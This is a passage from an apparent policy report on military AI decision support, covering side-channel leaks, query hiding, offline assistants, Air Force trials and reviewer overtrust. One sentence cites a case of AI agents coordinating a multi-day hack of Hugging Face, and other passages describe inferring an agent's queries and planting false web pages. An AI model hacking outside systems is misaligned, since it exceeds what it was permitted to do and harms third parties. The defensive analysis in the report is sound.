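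Even when chatbot traffic is encrypted, the pattern it forms can reveal the subject of a conversation, because most chatbots send their answers in small pieces whose sizes and timing remain visible. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, trained software to distinguish 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal from more than 11,000 unrelated questions. For 17 of the 28 models they tested, they estimated that an observer could find 5–20% of the conversations on that subject without any false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about it. They extrapolated this from a test in which the subject was much more common, so real traffic could well be harder to sort.

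For this attack, the observer must choose a subject in advance and collect examples of it, which a state could do for fuel, bridges or casualty evacuation. The models differed widely, with two Grok models among the most exposed and the Gemini models among the more resistant. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random filler to their messages. Against one model, this lowered the attack's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, though McDonald and Bar Or think that is probably enough to remove the practical risk for now.

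### From 5% to 30%

A hostile intelligence service can learn from a search without seeing the plan behind it. Suppose it puts the chance of an operation near town X in the coming week at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. It then notices a burst of searches about the town's roads, fuel stations and river crossings. If such a burst is eight times as likely when someone is planning an operation as when nobody is, the odds rise to 8 to 19, a probability of about 30%.

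The service probably wouldn't move its forces on a 30% chance, but it might use the searches to decide where to send a drone. If the drone finds parked fuel trucks, and those are five times as likely before an operation as at other times, the odds of an operation become 40 to 19, or about 68%.

A burst of searches reveals less when bursts are common. The factor of eight would result, for example, if bursts occurred before 80% of operations and in 10% of ordinary weeks. If staff searched just as heavily in 40% of ordinary weeks, the factor would fall to two and the observer's estimate would rise only to about 10%. If they searched that heavily every week, the estimate would stay at 5%.

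### How joggers revealed military bases

The best-known case of seemingly harmless data giving away military secrets is a world map published in late 2017 by Strava, whose app records runs and bicycle rides. The map combined more than a billion activities (WGBH, 2018). The following January, Nathan Ruser, an Australian conflict analyst, noticed that it clearly showed activity around US bases in war zones. According to Fortune (2018), exercise data from North America and Europe is too dense to interpret by eye, but in some war-torn regions hardly anybody except soldiers and aid workers wears a fitness tracker.

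Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018) shows how runs that aren't secret individually can reveal military activity. The map showed millions of jogs through Central Park in New York, but it could also show the patrol path of one soldier on a base. Soldiers who ran around the perimeter traced the outline of their base, and the map exposed a base in Niger that the public hadn't known about.

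A search can reveal military interest in a place when few other people look it up. A question about traffic in London is hard to pick out among millions of others, but perhaps only one person in a month looks up the weight limit of a farm bridge near the front. Military planners often most need information about places that few others search for, which makes their searches easier to notice.

The Pentagon later banned staff from using location features on work and personal devices, according to *US bases, troops are once again being exposed by Strava* (Slayton, 2026). Eight years on, Sky News found more than 1,300 Strava users who had logged workouts at military sites in Central Command's region, some of them during the war with Iran. At Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan, troops stopped posting runs in March 2026 and resumed in April, mostly around the barracks. An attack on the base's housing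 in July killed three soldiers.

That sequence doesn't show that Iran used Strava, since it had other ways to find the barracks of a well-known base. The wider danger is better established. Central Command told a US senator in April that it had received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch its personnel. Satter (2026), in *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says*, adds that as early as 2016 a US defence contractor used such data to follow special operations forces from their home bases to a staging post in Syria.

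Britain's Ministry of Defence told LBC that it doesn't consider fitness apps an operational threat and that the locations of its bases are public, but the apps' data also shows who works at a base and when they come and go. *Strava users sharing sensitive data from US bases targeted by Iran*, a comment on the website of the British defence institute RUSI, describes the apps as a well-documented source of intelligence for over eight years. If a ban on a jogging app has failed for that long, a rule that staff must be careful what they type into a chatbot will probably fail too, particularly where commanders have ordered them to use one.

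### Files uploaded to a public chatbot

People also give sensitive material to AI systems directly. In January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had uploaded government contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. CISA, which defends federal networks against hackers, is part of the Department of Homeland Security. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* reports that the uploads set off security alerts and an internal review by the department.

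None of the documents was classified, according to Public TV, but officials had marked some of them "for official use only". The department had blocked ChatGPT for most of its staff. Pandagle (2026) reports in *CISA Acting Director's ChatGPT Uploads Again Draw Internal Anonymous Claims* that the department later confirmed Gottumukkala had temporary permission to use ChatGPT. US Senator Grassley (2026) wrote to Gottumukkala in February about the uploads and the review.

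No adversary is known to have obtained the files, so the damage may have been slight, but the case shows how safeguards can fall short. The monitoring software raised several alerts in the first week of August alone, though only after files had been uploaded. The block on ChatGPT would have stopped the uploads if the department hadn't exempted a senior official, who was likely to handle more sensitive documents than most of the people it still applied to.

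A platform such as GenAI.mil reduces this risk by giving staff an approved place for unclassified files, but it does less to protect their searches. Even if Gemini on that platform reads only a stored copy of the web, so that websites don't see an officer's visit, Google's servers still have to process the search.

Agents with internet access have also acted on outside systems without permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated a several-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

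### Disguised and delayed queries

The mildest remedy is to keep searching but make the searches harder to interpret. Military and intelligence staff use "managed attribution", controlling what a website can learn about its visitor, for instance by making the visit appear to come from an ordinary home connection in another country. The U.S. Army's *Army Directive 2025-15 (Use of Publicly Available Information for Intelligence Activities)* (2025) ties intelligence staff's online work to tiers of managed attribution. It also separates research, in which a person only views a page, from collection, in which the person copies or saves it. This distinction is easier to apply to a person using a browser than to an AI system, which has to copy a page's text into its input to read it.

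Managed attribution hides who sends a query but not what the query asks. If a user who appears to be in an ordinary suburb looks up every bridge on one road in a war zone, an observer can guess that the queries have a military purpose.

If a system sends all questions in batches at fixed hours, an observer can't connect a burst of questions with a meeting that ended ten minutes earlier. The batches still grow before an operation unless the system pads them to a constant size. Staff would also need an exception for urgent questions, since a convoy that leaves in twenty minutes can't wait for the next batch, and an observer could infer from any question sent under the exception that something was urgent.

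Decoy questions hide the real one among false ones. In tests by Jeong and colleagues, adding one decoy lowered the score for recovering a question's purpose from 77% to 61%, but adding five lowered it only to about 57%. With five decoys, the agent has to do roughly six times as much searching, visiting 420 to 840 websites per question, which could be slow and costly over a satellite link. Decoys also have to be plausible, because an enemy with other intelligence can discard those about places where the force has no troops. Someone who knows the real plans may therefore have to choose them.

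Visiting fewer sites uses fewer resources and can also make a question's purpose harder to recover. Jeong and colleagues found that when agents visited a tenth of the sites, a language model rated their reports almost as highly as the originals (8.54 against 8.55), while the score for recovering the question's purpose again fell to 61%. But their agents were answering broad research questions, for which many sites repeat the same facts. For a question about one bridge, an omitted site may be the only one that has the answer.

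### Local copies and one-way transfer

A stronger approach is to collect public material before anyone needs it and search the stored copy. For example, an armed force could download the road authority's notices on all 400 bridges in a region every night. The authority's server would receive the same 400 requests whether or not anyone was planning a convoy, so the enemy's 5% estimate would stay at 5%. The officer could then ask about the bridge at town X on the military's own computer, where no outsider would see the question. This works only if the downloads are routine, because starting them a week before an operation would produce another burst of requests.

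Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, tested a version of this idea against a website owner who tries to infer an agent's question from the links it follows. Their defence fetches a fixed number of pages regardless of the question and lets the agent choose among them only after they are stored locally. It cut the attacker's score for recovering what the user had asked about from 0.89 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect, without extra work for the language model. The attacker still gets some information. Four existing defences that look for hostile instructions or forbidden transfers changed the score by less than 0.03, because the agent never sent anything that looked secret.

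The copy can sit on a network that has no way to send data out. Data can enter that network through a data diode, a device with a transmitter on the outer side, a receiver on the inner side and no path back. A computer connected to the internet downloads the road notices and sends them through the diode. Because the receiver can't report a missing piece, the sender has to repeat the data or add extra information from which the receiver can rebuild any missing piece. People can also carry data in on a disk, but a disk that travels in both directions can take secrets out.

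One-way transfer protects confidentiality almost completely as long as nobody adds another connection. It does not make the information more accurate, because a data diode lets planted pages through as well as true ones.

Deciding in advance what to copy is the harder practical problem. When an officer needs a page that isn't in the collection, the force has to send a query after all, by another route. Collections therefore work best for predictable needs such as maps, road notices, weather and regional news, and poorly for unexpected ones, such as a rumour that started an hour ago on a site nobody had thought to include.

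### A laptop with a manual

Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built a fully offline assistant for air operations and compared it with four image analysts of the Brazilian Air Force. The analysts' job includes identifying radars, antennas and command posts in reconnaissance photographs by matching them with descriptions in a technical manual. Secrecy rules prevent them from sending the photographs or the manual to an outside service.

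The assistant ran on a Windows laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory and an 8-gigabyte graphics card. Before anyone asked a question, software cut the documents into overlapping passages. For each diagram, it extracted any printed text and had a small vision model write a caption, so that a text search could find the diagrams too. When a question arrived, a fast search picked the 20 passages closest to it in meaning. A slower program then compared each passage with the question and kept at most five. A language model wrote an answer from those passages and cited the source documents.

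The test had ten multiple-choice questions, in Portuguese, about radio waves and antennas. The analysts could consult the manual but not the assistant. Three of the four answered all ten correctly, and the fourth got eight. Dantas and colleagues put the same questions to three language models in two modes, one asking only for the letter of the answer and the other also asking for a short justification.

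| Who took the test | Correct out of 10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Four analysts | 10, 10, 10 and 8 | 26, 42, 23 and 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion parameters), letter only | 8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, with justification | 8 | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14 billion), letter only | 8 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with justification | 8 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), letter only | 7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1, with justification | 5 | 7.4 |

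The system's score equalled the lowest of the four human scores, which averaged 9.5, though Dantas and colleagues write in their abstract that it "matches the human score (8/10)". The headline time of 7.1 minutes is for letter answers with no justification for an analyst to check. Qwen took 20.3 minutes when it also gave the justification, which Dantas and colleagues call essential for auditing. That was longer than the time taken by the analyst who also scored eight.

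The test had only ten questions, so eight correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Dantas and colleagues didn't run the models without the manual, so it isn't clear how much the document search contributed. They also didn't compare the laptop with a large online model. The three language models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models of the same size would probably do better.

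The study also did not test the assistant on the most important task, writing a report on a photograph of an electronic target. Each analyst wrote one by hand, and they rated its mental demand at 6 out of 7 on average, which shows that help would be welcome. The assistant accepts images, but no test measured how well it interprets them. Dantas and colleagues present the work as a pilot and plan to compare reports written with and without the assistant next.

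When a user marks an answer as bad and adds a comment, the software turns the comment into a rule for later answers. This feature deserves more caution than it receives in the paper. In the paper's example, a reviewer asked for numbered lists and soon got them. A mistaken analyst or a hostile insider could just as easily teach the assistant a wrong way to identify a radar, even if the system is offline.

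Still, the design suits this job, because the manual changes rarely and an analyst can look up a cited passage.

### How quickly a closed system goes out of date

A closed system is accurate only as long as its stored data match the world. Suppose that the sites in a target database change use at a constant rate of 2% a year and that nobody updates the entries. The share of entries that are wrong after t years is 1 − exp(−0.02t), so about 18% would be wrong after ten years. The record of the Minab school was about ten years old when US forces relied on it.

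At the 1 in 100 daily chance of closure assumed earlier, a bridge record has the same 18% chance of being wrong after twenty days. How often a force has to refresh its copy therefore depends on the subject. To keep fewer than 1% of entries wrong, it would have to check the buildings about every six months and the bridges every day. A nightly one-way transfer is barely enough for the bridges, though it is more than enough for the buildings.

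A closed system with a public map that staff replaced every few months would have shown the school in Minab years before the strike. This weakens the argument that targeting systems need live internet access to avoid similar strikes. Live access is much more valuable for information on roads, weather and troop movements, but queries on those subjects also reveal the most about an operation.

The 2% figure is only an illustration. The constant rate is a simplification, because buildings probably change use more often in a country at war, where schools become shelters and factories move. An armed force with limited staff should first check the entries where a change would put civilians at risk.

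Closed systems can also narrow what people think to look for. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Army Introduction to Open Source Intelligence* quotes an older US Army manual on how reliance on classified databases "has often left Soldiers uninformed" about what was freely available. The soldiers had little practice in using public sources, so a better database wouldn't have solved the problem.

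### Secure computers are scarce

Closed systems can be large. The US military has run Claude on classified information through Palantir's software. In May 2025, the Army announced that its own chatbot platform would reach SIPRNET, the military's network for secret information, by the end of that month (U.S. Army, *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*, 2025). But the Army had bought only limited use, and units that wanted more after a 30-day trial had to pay for it.

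A closed network can't simply rent spare computers from a commercial provider when demand rises. In September 2026, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, described computing power as one of the department's biggest challenges, according to Harper. Mazol said the department can't train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. The department has asked Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a programme that would build data centres that the government owns and contractors run.

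The Brazilian assistant needed no training, on secret data or otherwise, because it relied on document search. But even running a finished model is slow on weak hardware. The two larger models didn't fit in the laptop's graphics memory, so it kept moving data back and forth, and Qwen took about two minutes per question to give an answer with a justification. The smaller Llama fitted and could pick a letter in three seconds, but it made more mistakes. If 50 officers at a headquarters each asked Qwen 20 questions a day that needed a justification, the answers would take about 34 hours on that laptop, so the headquarters would need at least two laptops running day and night.

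### Data centres as targets

An enemy may try to destroy the computers wherever they are. During Iran's retaliation for the US and Israeli attack in early March 2026, a strike hit an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Amazon shut it down temporarily. Power and connection problems were reported at another Amazon data centre, in Bahrain, on 2 March during Iranian strikes on US assets in the capital. The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) warns that Iran may come to treat data centres much as it treats oil facilities.

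The strikes demonstrate a danger, but no public evidence shows that either centre ran a US military decision-support system, so they do not show that the danger has affected a military decision. They also show why a second site nearby is a poor backup. If two centres each had an independent 5% chance of being out of service on a given day, both would be down on one day in 400. But the risks are not independent, because a missile campaign against the Gulf states threatens both centres in the same week.

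Moving data to a distant country, as Ukraine did with Delta, keeps it out of missile range but makes every user depend on a long-distance connection. Mazol wants secure computing in the regions where the military expects to fight, including units in containers close to the troops. This would shorten the connection but put the computers within missile range. Containers can move, and many small ones are harder to destroy than one large building, though each can run only a smaller model or serve fewer people.

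The most self-contained option is a laptop with its own copy of the documents. It would keep working after a strike on every data centre in the region, but anyone who captured it would also have the documents.

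## Experiments on people working with decision-support AI

In US Air Force trials, AI software wrote battle plans in seconds, and the best tool produced workable plans more often than military staff did. The trials provide much less evidence about whether people notice the software's errors, and no published account of them mentions false web pages. In other experiments, people often accepted wrong advice from an AI system, and explanations and citations tended to raise their trust more than their accuracy.

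### The Air Force's DASH trials

The Air Force began a series of two-week trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) in Las Vegas in April 2025. Teams from several companies and one from the Air Force build planning tools. Battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, then try the tools in simulated combat. A related trial, MASH, linked several tools.

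| Trial | Task for the software | Compared with | Speed | Workable plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Propose responses to battlefield problems | The same staff without AI | 7 times faster | No share given; errors "on par" with people's |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Crews without AI | 10 plans in 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | About 70% for one tool |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Write plans of action | Staff without AI | Under 1 minute, against about 19 | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |
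| MASH, May 2026 | Identify, match and plan in sequence | One captain's team a week earlier | 5 or 6 tasks in the time of one | Not given |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and write plans | Runs without AI | Faster, but no figure | Not given |

In DASH-1, US and Canadian staff worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with AI tools, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Because everyone used the tools on the second run, some of the improvement may have come from practice. Having half the staff use the tools on the first run instead would have shown how much of it did.

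The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that in the DASH-2 experiment, two companies each used software to generate more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute each, checking 6,000 solutions would take a person 100 hours. The software ranked its answers, so nobody had to read them all, but the Air Force has not said how often the top-ranked answer was right.

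Officers described the quality of these plans differently. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, said the software's error rates were similar to people's (DefenseScoop, *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, 2025). Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the same team, said the machine-made plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). He gave the example of a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather (The War Zone, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*).

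Both officers can be right, because at the same error rate, more plans means more bad plans. If 30% of plans fail, people who write three will produce about one bad plan, while software that writes 6,000 will produce 1,800. Mistakes like the infrared weapon also take expertise to spot. If an officer needs two minutes to check each plan, checking ten takes 20 minutes, which is longer than the staff in DASH-2 took to write three themselves.

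The 97% figure from DASH-3, the most impressive result, compares the best tool with people in general. The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives no figures for the other tools. Ohlund listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training, and gave them an hour under pressure. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which some people forgot or misremembered. The company with the best tool had reformatted all the data in advance so its software could read it. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

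The organisers of DASH-3 also simulated weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The trial therefore doesn't show whether developers had fixed mistakes like the one about infrared weapons and clouds.

The Air Force judged the plans itself, although it also runs the programme and hopes to buy such software. Its research laboratory collected data on how the operators performed. The public accounts don't give the number of plans graded or indicate whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine.

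Errors can also spread from one tool to the next when tools are linked. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that in MASH, one company's tool identified objects, another's chose weapons and a third's wrote plans. If each tool were right 90% of the time and nobody corrected anything in between, all three steps would be right only 73% of the time. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes how laboratory software measured runs with and without the tools in the latest trial, but gives no error rates.

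No published account of DASH or MASH mentions web search or planted false information. Ohlund's statement that observers saw no hallucinations in DASH-3 therefore applies to software working from a short briefing the organisers chose. A tool could pass that test and still rely on a false web page about a bridge.

### Trusting AI too much or too little

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries some deliberately wrong advice to test whether they would catch it. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

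Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Participants also switched more often in harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice. Much of the advice was correct, so switching was often the right choice, and these rates measure reliance on AI rather than mistakes.

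In May 2025 Horowitz and Kahn, with Laura Resnick Samotin, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

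Military education may explain the difference, but the groups also differed in skill. During practice, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. Members of the public identified 52%, about what they would get by guessing, which gave them good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they could not adjust for the three years between the two surveys, during which many people started using chatbots. The cadets were students, and experienced officers might behave differently.

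*What is Human in Judgment?* also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make undue distrust far more common than undue trust. That figure is probably too high. The study describes counting only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice, and the AI should have contradicted the cadet in roughly half of them. Since the study counts 516, it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, and to treat cadets who kept a correct answer in those trials as having rejected correct advice.

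People sometimes trust machines too little, with serious results. The study cites the US warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from their combat system. According to The War Zone, in a test several years ago by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant because he thought it would endanger him.

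The cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the AI or analyst as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Relying on such descriptions is reasonable if they are true, but in this experiment they were unrelated to accuracy because the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random. An officer who relies on similar descriptions might trust a system's advice too much because of a label such as Impact Level 5, which concerns security rather than accuracy.

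Skill at a task only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

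These radiologists did much worse than the cadets, even though they were experts. One likely reason is that rating a mammogram takes more judgement than matching a wing to a picture. The radiologists had also just seen the system get ten cases right in a row, and the cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. A planner using a chatbot is more like the radiologists, because questions about roads can be ambiguous, the chatbot is usually right, and the planner sees its summary before settling on an answer.

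Overtrust in AI seems to persist when the stakes are higher, at least in simulations. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes a test in which 135 students saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, then had to tell enemies from civilian allies at the places a drone visited. The students trusted the AI's advice too much. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians' diagnoses suffered from automation bias when a language model gave them wrong advice.

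### Explanations and citations

Many of the tools in DASH-2 gave reasons for their rankings, which made battle managers more confident, according to DefenseScoop. That confidence is useful only when the answer is good, and several experiments have tested whether explanations help people tell good answers from bad ones.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions alone, then again after seeing an AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. They were right 49.8% of the time after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation, but the explanation made them more confident. The researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they could probably have done much better by copying every answer. People who were more confident at the start were less likely to accept an answer that contradicted theirs.

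Persuasive explanations may make an AI's mistakes harder to catch. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people follow its predictions more often, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. Accuracy did not improve on average. People also took longer to decide, which would matter to a convoy commander who had only ten minutes to make a decision.

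Not every study finds that explanations increase trust. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared two kinds of explanation with no explanation. Average confidence was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale, and people in the three groups reported relying on the AI to a similar extent. The effect of explanations probably depends on the wording and the task, so an armed force would have to test the ones its own software produces.

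A more promising approach seems to be telling users how uncertain an answer is. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) cites several studies in which this reduced reliance. It also cites evidence that people notice inconsistent answers more readily than incorrect ones. A chatbot that always repeats the same false report might therefore seem more reliable than one whose answers switch between two honest but conflicting sources.

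In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the researchers had chosen the citations at random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but checking may not have been the cause, since participants chose whether to check and some may have done so because they were already suspicious.

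Most users probably won't check an AI system's sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study of AI-assisted search in which participants rarely clicked on source links.

### A thousand targets in a day

Even a reviewer who wants to open every source needs time to do so. At the start of the Iran war, the United States struck 1,000 targets in a day, an average of one every 86 seconds. If checking each target took 20 minutes, an illustrative figure, checking all of them would take about 333 hours, which would require 42 people working eight-hour shifts with no breaks. Requiring two people to check each target independently would raise the number to 84.

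The average also doesn't account for surges. With 42 reviewers split across three shifts, 14 are at work at any time. If half of the 1,000 targets arrive within four hours, those 14 can check 168 of them in that time, and the other 332 have to wait or be acted on unchecked.

Many targets are buildings that a force has known about for years, so staff can check them before a war begins. Two people could check 1,000 targets in about three weeks. Some checks would be up to three weeks old on the first day of the war, so staff would need to look again for recent changes. If 800 of that day's targets needed only a three-minute second look and 200 were new, the work would take about 107 hours and require 14 people instead of 42. Checking early also leaves time to investigate whatever looks wrong, and that may matter more than needing fewer staff.

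Faster software doesn't shorten any of these checks, and it adds to the work if it proposes more targets. An armed force that uses AI to double its list of targets therefore needs about twice as many reviewers, unless it accepts a less careful review.

### What working with a web-connected system requires

The experiments suggest what staff need to work safely with a system that reads the web. None of the military trials involved such a system, so the experimental support for each requirement is indirect.

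| Requirement | In the bridge example | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Source and age beside each claim | "One lane open (road authority, Tuesday)" | Mostly argument |
| Facts separate from inferences | "Open to cars" as a report, "trucks can cross" as a guess | Mostly argument |
| An independent second source | A drone image or a call to a nearby unit | Argument |
| Time and authority to refuse | The convoy waits until the officer has checked | Some experiments for time, argument for authority |
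| Training on planted errors | Exercises that include a false report about a bridge | Experiments |
| Practice without the system | Planning a route from maps and reports | Some experiments, partly argument |

The result with random citations shows why a link alone doesn't establish provenance. The officer should see the source and date without clicking. The date should be when somebody observed the bridge, since a page published today may describe its condition last month. Officers would plausibly pay attention to such labels, but these experiments didn't test that.

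Separating facts from inferences also helps officers see which statements they can check. Someone can check whether a bridge is standing today, but not whether the enemy will shell it tomorrow. Probasco and colleagues compare questions like the second to the next flip of a fair coin, which stays unpredictable no matter how many past flips have been recorded. If the software puts both statements in one confidently worded paragraph, the fact can make the forecast seem more credible than it is.

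The second source must have its own observation of the bridge, because web pages often copy one another. The argument for this requirement is probabilistic, and these studies did not measure how well people recognise copied reports. A drone image meets the requirement, and whoever planted a false page probably can't alter it.

Horowitz and Kahn's results give some support for allowing more time, since people followed advice more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds could combine shorter deadlines with hidden features of the aircraft, so it isn't clear how much of the effect came from time pressure. The case for authority rests on argument rather than experiments. *What is Human in Judgment?* points out that procedures that direct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants can cause harm even if no individual is biased.

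Training with planted errors has the best experimental support. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review which found that people made more errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. The mammogram experiment fits this pattern, since the radiologists had first seen ten correct suggestions. Planting errors in an exercise could teach officers that a usually reliable system can still fail. Instructors would have to remove the false reports afterwards and avoid planting too many. If one answer in five is wrong in training but only one in a hundred in service, officers may learn to reject good advice.

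Practising without the system keeps staff able to work when the connection fails, but it may not correct errors they learned from a faulty system. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which people classified medical images with a biased AI system and then without it, and they continued to make its errors on their own. Officers who practise without the system therefore need an instructor or an answer key so they can see when they are repeating its mistakes.

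CSET also proposes requiring each unit to renew its certification regularly and appoint an officer to record AI failures and user mistakes, much as the armed services already record accidents. These records would show which errors to plant in the next exercise. Both proposals also rest on argument rather than experiments.

### Measuring whether human review works

Critics of human review argue that it can become a formality. The mammogram experiment supports this concern, because experienced professionals who were free to disagree still accepted many wrong suggestions. An armed force can find out whether its own reviewers do better by measuring how well they catch errors.

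Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well people review recommendations. If 5% of a system's recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything is right 95% of the time and catches no errors. Commanders need to know what share of wrong recommendations their reviewers reject and what share of right ones they accept. The West Point study suggests a way to measure both, by mixing recommendations known to be right or wrong and recording what people do with each. Even a small test can expose a serious problem. If a reviewer catches none of 20 planted errors, they are very unlikely to catch more than about 14% of similar errors in real work.

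Software can also record whether a reviewer opened the sources and for how long. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, confirmed that how intensively people check the AI's output affects the quality of their decisions. Viewing records are easier to collect than test results but also easier to manipulate. If commanders judge reviewers by how many links they open, reviewers will open links without reading them.

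Tests of how people respond to wrong recommendations don't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no warning. The West Point experiment could not measure these errors. They matter for targeting because some users of Maven reportedly took the lack of a warning about the Minab school as a sign that its record was sound. To test for them, instructors could place a school next to a target in an exercise, make sure the software doesn't mention it, and see whether the reviewer finds it.

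Experiments should also measure how commanders respond to reviewers' decisions. If reviewers reject 30 targets and a commander approves 25 of them without new evidence, the review has changed only five decisions.

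## How these systems are tested and which rules cover them

The main US rule on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only advises people. Officials have described months of security testing for a military chatbot, but there appears to be no published test of whether officers make better or worse decisions with a system that reads the web. A simulation of language models choosing targets and a count of civilian deaths in Somalia are relevant to this question but do not answer it. A trial to answer it would probably take only weeks.

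### A rule for weapons but not for advice

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which may engage only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. That definition applies however the operator selected them. If an analyst picks a building from a ranked list, the directive may govern the missile but doesn't govern the software that ranked the buildings.

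In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways call this a critical gap. They blame it on the assumption that such software preserves human judgement because a person still makes the decision. They argue that the software has already narrowed the choices by the time that person sees them. The Minab strike fits this argument, since commanders received the school as one recommended target among many.

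The directive needs a limit, because a rule for all software that informs a commander would cover spreadsheets and weather forecasts. The wider definition that Bondar and Mande proposed for CSIS would still exclude software that only advises. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also cover advisory systems. They want a named person to be accountable for every engagement in which AI proposed the target, and operators to review each AI-generated target at every stage. They also want legal reviews, and logs that include the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Investigators could use such a log to see which web page a model relied on, but they would still need to check whether the page was true.

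Both proposals concern the use of force. They probably would not cover an assistant that routes a convoy across a bridge, because it does not recommend a target, even though a wrong answer could get the drivers killed.

Extending the directive would also extend its vaguest requirement, that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Just Security notes that US diplomats described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the setting. That vagueness may suit a weapon with a single function, but an assistant that answers questions about everything from fuel to targets needs a more exact rule, such as a list of decisions that nobody may make on the basis of its answer alone.

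A UN treaty on autonomous weapons, if countries agree to negotiate one, would probably not cover systems such as Maven either. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of an article in The Intercept, reports that these systems fall outside the UN definition because it requires a single system to both select and strike a target.

### Orders and draft laws in 2026

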